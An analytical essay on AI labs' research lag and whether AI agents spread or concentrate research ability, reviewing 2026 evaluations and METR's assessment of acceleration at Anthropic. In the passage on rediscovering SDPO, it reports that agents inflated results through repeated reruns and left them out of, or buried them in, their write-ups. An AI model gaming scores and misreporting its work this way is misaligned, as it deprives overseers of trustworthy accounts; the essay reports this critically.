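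Lin talked mostly about chips. Lin said that American compute may exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. Lin saw some advantage in being poor, because it forces people to design the model and the computing system together. But Alibaba had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked Lin whether models would still be transformers by then. Lin didn't know. Models were still transformers three years later, and Lin regretted not having pushed the idea harder.

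Tang was the most pessimistic about the present, saying that the gap between China and America "might still be widening". Chinese open-weight releases had made some people think that China had overtaken America, Tang said, but most American models are closed. The gap had grown on Epoch AI's index during the previous year, though Kimi K3 narrowed it six months later. Tang was more hopeful about the future, partly because young Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks and partly because universities that once had practically no chips now had some.

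### Talent, compute or risk

A shortage of able people is the weakest of the three explanations. Chinese teams could not work out proven ideas as quickly as Yao describes without plenty of talent, and DeepSeek recruited most of its researchers in China. But many of the best Chinese researchers work in America. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian attributes this largely to pay, which is roughly eight times higher at the American labs, and to the compute that researchers there can use, which would mean that the shortage of chips causes much of the shortage of people.

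Compute explains the size of the lag better. Li said on the panel that compute at each leading company grows about tenfold a year. If so, a lab with a tenth of the compute has what the leaders had a year ago. It also has a year's worth of newer methods, many of them published, and perhaps some distilled data, so it should be somewhat less than a year behind. Epoch AI and CAISI find a lag of about that size. Li's growth rate is a round number, and nobody outside the companies knows their full compute budgets. Still, Epoch AI thinks, without much confidence, that the lag has stayed steady because the compute gap has.

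In late 2026, Washington tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that had been renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases, and estimates of how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones went up. But over the same months, American labs were making distillation harder and releasing much stronger models, so any of these changes could have widened the gap.

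The reluctance to take risks better explains why Chinese labs have followed without leading, but part of that reluctance comes from the shortage of compute. Suppose each unproven idea has a one in ten chance of working. A lab with enough compute to try 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. A lab with enough to try only two has a 19% chance, and will probably end the year with nothing to sell, so avoiding such bets is sensible whatever its culture. With a hundred times the compute, the same researchers might take as many risks as Americans do.

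Chinese labs have also passed up some new ideas that were cheap to test. DeepSeek already had the training algorithm for reasoning models and could afford the run, yet it released nothing comparable to o1 until OpenAI had shown that the idea worked. Its base model may have held it back, but the episode fits the preference for proven ideas that Yao described. China's largest technology companies, which have far more money and chips than DeepSeek, haven't led a major change in method either. Limited compute therefore probably accounts for most of the months-long lag, while the preference for proven ideas helps explain why Chinese labs haven't taken the lead.

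### What became of 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee's own company, 01.AI, which he founded in 2023, reached the limit of this strategy early. It was good at training general models cheaply. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, and Lee said training it had cost about $3 million.

Three months later Lee announced that 01.AI would stop pursuing the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford. It set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and much of its training team moved there. Lee denied reports that Alibaba was buying the company. By the spring of 2025, 01.AI was helping businesses use DeepSeek's models. It had engineers who could follow the frontier, but there was little reason to pay for another model once DeepSeek was giving away a better one.

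## AI systems as researchers

A lab that can't attract able researchers may soon be able to pay for AI agents that do the same work. These agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, already do much of the programming in AI research, but they would also need to choose experiments and interpret the results. The leading companies sell the best agents, however, and can use a new model before anyone else. Whether AI spreads research skill or concentrates it depends first on what agents can do, which several groups tested in 2026.

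### Rediscovering a training method

In the test closest to real invention, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on one chip, worth about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour.

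Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Somebody therefore has to check everything such an agent produces, and a team without good researchers is the least able to do that.

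Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. That result is a problem for the catch-up view because the agent, much like Collins's laser builders, had the published method but could not make it work as well as its inventors had.

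The test covers only one method, though, which Owen and Bye chose because it had worked. Most human research projects don't produce a method as successful as SDPO either, so the test holds an agent's single attempt to a higher standard than a typical researcher would face.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research questions that have no score to improve. It used the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about how a language model's personality traits are organised, and the other was about detecting when the data tables given to a model no longer resemble those it learned from. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate money for chips to write a paper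 on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The human researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like the researchers' early ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small data sets. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model use.

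The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The blind reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so the results don't rule out that the reviewers would reject any paper.

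Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the results were not specific to one model. Anthropic has released stronger models since, but nobody has published the same test on them.

### Experiments with a score

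Agents do far better when a clear score tells them whether an experiment worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste separately from programming skill, using eight small research tasks such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

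Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little compute a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = expert's compute to reach a score ÷ model's compute to reach the same score

The expert is whoever did best on the task, out of two or more people. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, had 0.84. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The AI Futures Project guesses that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. That figure and Opus 5.5's multiplier are not on quite the same scale, but on tasks like these, a company can now rent an agent that beats experienced researchers by a margin comparable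 to the gap between the best researchers and the median.

The tasks are easier than frontier research, partly because each fits on one chip and the researcher can check a result within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the rule, but the drop fits what happened to the two NeurIPS papers.

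The agents mostly combined known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions, and it found no components that were missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of them were combinations of existing components. The test therefore provides little evidence about anyone's ability to invent, but it does cover what a follower mostly needs to do.

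Frontier models' compute multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The models are quickly getting faster at matching a good human, but their ability to surpass one is improving much more slowly. If the same holds for larger projects, agents will be more useful to companies that are catching up than to companies trying to lead.

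### Can anyone measure taste?

TasteVal measures only part of research taste, because someone else had already picked the problem. Choosing the problem may matter most at a frontier lab. A benchmark from Anthropic tests a skill closer to that choice, deciding whether a proposed project is worth doing.

For this benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's choice between two proposals matched that of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. By chance alone, they would match half the time. The table shows the results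 for proposals that answer the same question.

| Researcher's own confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it did when the researcher was very confident afterwards, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only such confident judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the human choice on 60%, and the other models' scores could be due to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

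Agreement of 53% looks like evidence that taste doesn't exist, but a simple model gives a kinder interpretation. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, agreement of 68% implies 80%, and 77% implies 87%. A lab that makes hundreds of choices would gain a lot from people who are right 62% of the time. But researchers could also agree this often because they follow the same fashions, and the formula gives the same result in either case.

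Some of the disagreement seems fixable. Based on transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to not knowing earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, which only an experiment can settle. Experiments would not resolve the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently. The proposals were probably more alike than real ones, because a single model wrote them all and an earlier round of filtering had removed the weakest.

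A more basic problem is that the benchmark rewards agreement with other researchers. The few people who took larger networks seriously before everyone else would have done badly on a test like this, because most of their colleagues would have preferred other proposals. TasteVal avoids the problem by scoring what happened when the agent or the expert ran the experiment. So researchers can measure taste for small problems with quick answers, and can probably spot very large differences between proposals. Nobody has measured the ability to choose problems that take a year and millions of dollars to answer, which is what the largest pay packages are supposed to buy. If experienced people agree so little about proposals, a hiring panel can't reliably recognise that ability, which helps explain why labs pay for past results.

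### Faster progress at Anthropic

These tests measure agents working alone, but most researchers at leading labs use agents as assistants. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how this affects a whole company by reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the pace was 1.9 times as fast. That figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*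 (2026).

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Another possible cause is the rapid growth of Anthropic's research staff. METR had staffing data, but outsiders can't check how it separated the effect of staff growth from that of AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

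In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher estimate, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The difference between 12 and 2 is also roughly what one would expect if people now write code much faster but still wait for the same chips to run experiments.

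Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If that is right, part of Anthropic's advantage is know-how about using AI in research, which rivals could copy from a description much more easily than they could copy a stronger model.

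### The argument that AI spreads research skill

Agents can do much of the engineering that slowed the teams copying GPT-3, but they are better at some parts than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. Their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

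Anyone outside a few restricted countries can buy most of this ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A 30-person company such as Arcee would probably gain more from these models than a lab with hundreds of excellent engineers, because extra engineering help is more valuable to a team that is short of engineers.

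Star researchers could also become less valuable if AI systems acquire their taste. If a model had the taste of a top researcher, a company could run a thousand copies of it, and Rosen's superstar effect would weaken because quality would no longer be scarce. Epoch AI adds that the gain from copying a top researcher depends on how much better that person is than others. If differences in pay exaggerate differences in ability, a thousand copies of a star would do little more than a thousand copies of a good researcher.

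### The argument that AI concentrates it

Leading labs can use models that nobody else can buy. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the oldest had been available inside the company for about three months by the end of METR's work. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could still suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders therefore see the acceleration late, and METR concluded that even Anthropic's public risk report from August understated it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

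Agents also use a lot of compute. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million a year. If all 30 people at a company like Arcee used as much as the median OpenAI researcher, the bill would be $18 million a year, almost what Arcee spent on training four models. OpenAI itself presumably pays well below the list price.

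More spending seems to improve research, at least up to a point. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while it waited for results was 1.38 times as efficient with its experiments and cost 53% more. The 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

A small calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's experiment compute, and its researchers get 1.5 times as much from each experiment:

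effective gap = 10 × 1.5 = 15

If both companies buy the same AI researcher, and it is better than anyone on either side, the 1.5 for talent becomes 1 and the gap falls to 10, all of it from compute. But suppose the leader uses each new model for three months before selling it. At TasteVal's rate of improvement, the leader's model is then about twice as efficient as the one the follower can buy. The gap grows to 20, which leaves the follower worse off than when people did all the research. These numbers depend on a trend from tasks that fit on one chip, so only the direction of the change is informative.

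On this reasoning, when good agents are for sale, ordinary differences in ability matter less, and chips and early access matter more. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their chips highly too. When they were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute in one question and 40% of its staff in another.

Star researchers could still become more valuable by directing agents, as Epoch AI predicts. That prediction depends on agents remaining better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do, as they were in the two NeurIPS projects. If agents learn to choose problems, the prediction could easily be wrong.

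### What would favour each argument

The lag in months is harder to interpret when the leaders are speeding up, because the same lag then means a larger gap in ability. At the frontier's usual pace on Epoch AI's index, a follower four months behind trails by about five points. If the frontier rose twice as fast, that follower would trail by about nine points. To keep the gap at five points, followers would have to halve their lag to two months.

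If AI spreads research skill, small companies without frontier staff should start to match leading models faster than Arcee, which took six months or more, and without a bigger budget. Agents that anyone can buy should pass the tests they failed in 2026, such as rediscovering SDPO or writing a paper that the original authors would accept. Pay for ordinary researchers should also fall relative to the price of compute.

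If AI concentrates research ability in the leading labs, the gap between their internal and public models should grow, and they should take longer to sell the models they use themselves. Chinese labs seemed to be falling further behind in late 2026, which fits this argument but could have other causes.

METR has published this kind of assessment only for Anthropic. The most useful evidence would be a similar assessment of a company that is behind, such as Moonshot or Arcee. If agents that anyone can buy had also doubled that company's rate of progress, Anthropic's acceleration would not be much of an advantage.
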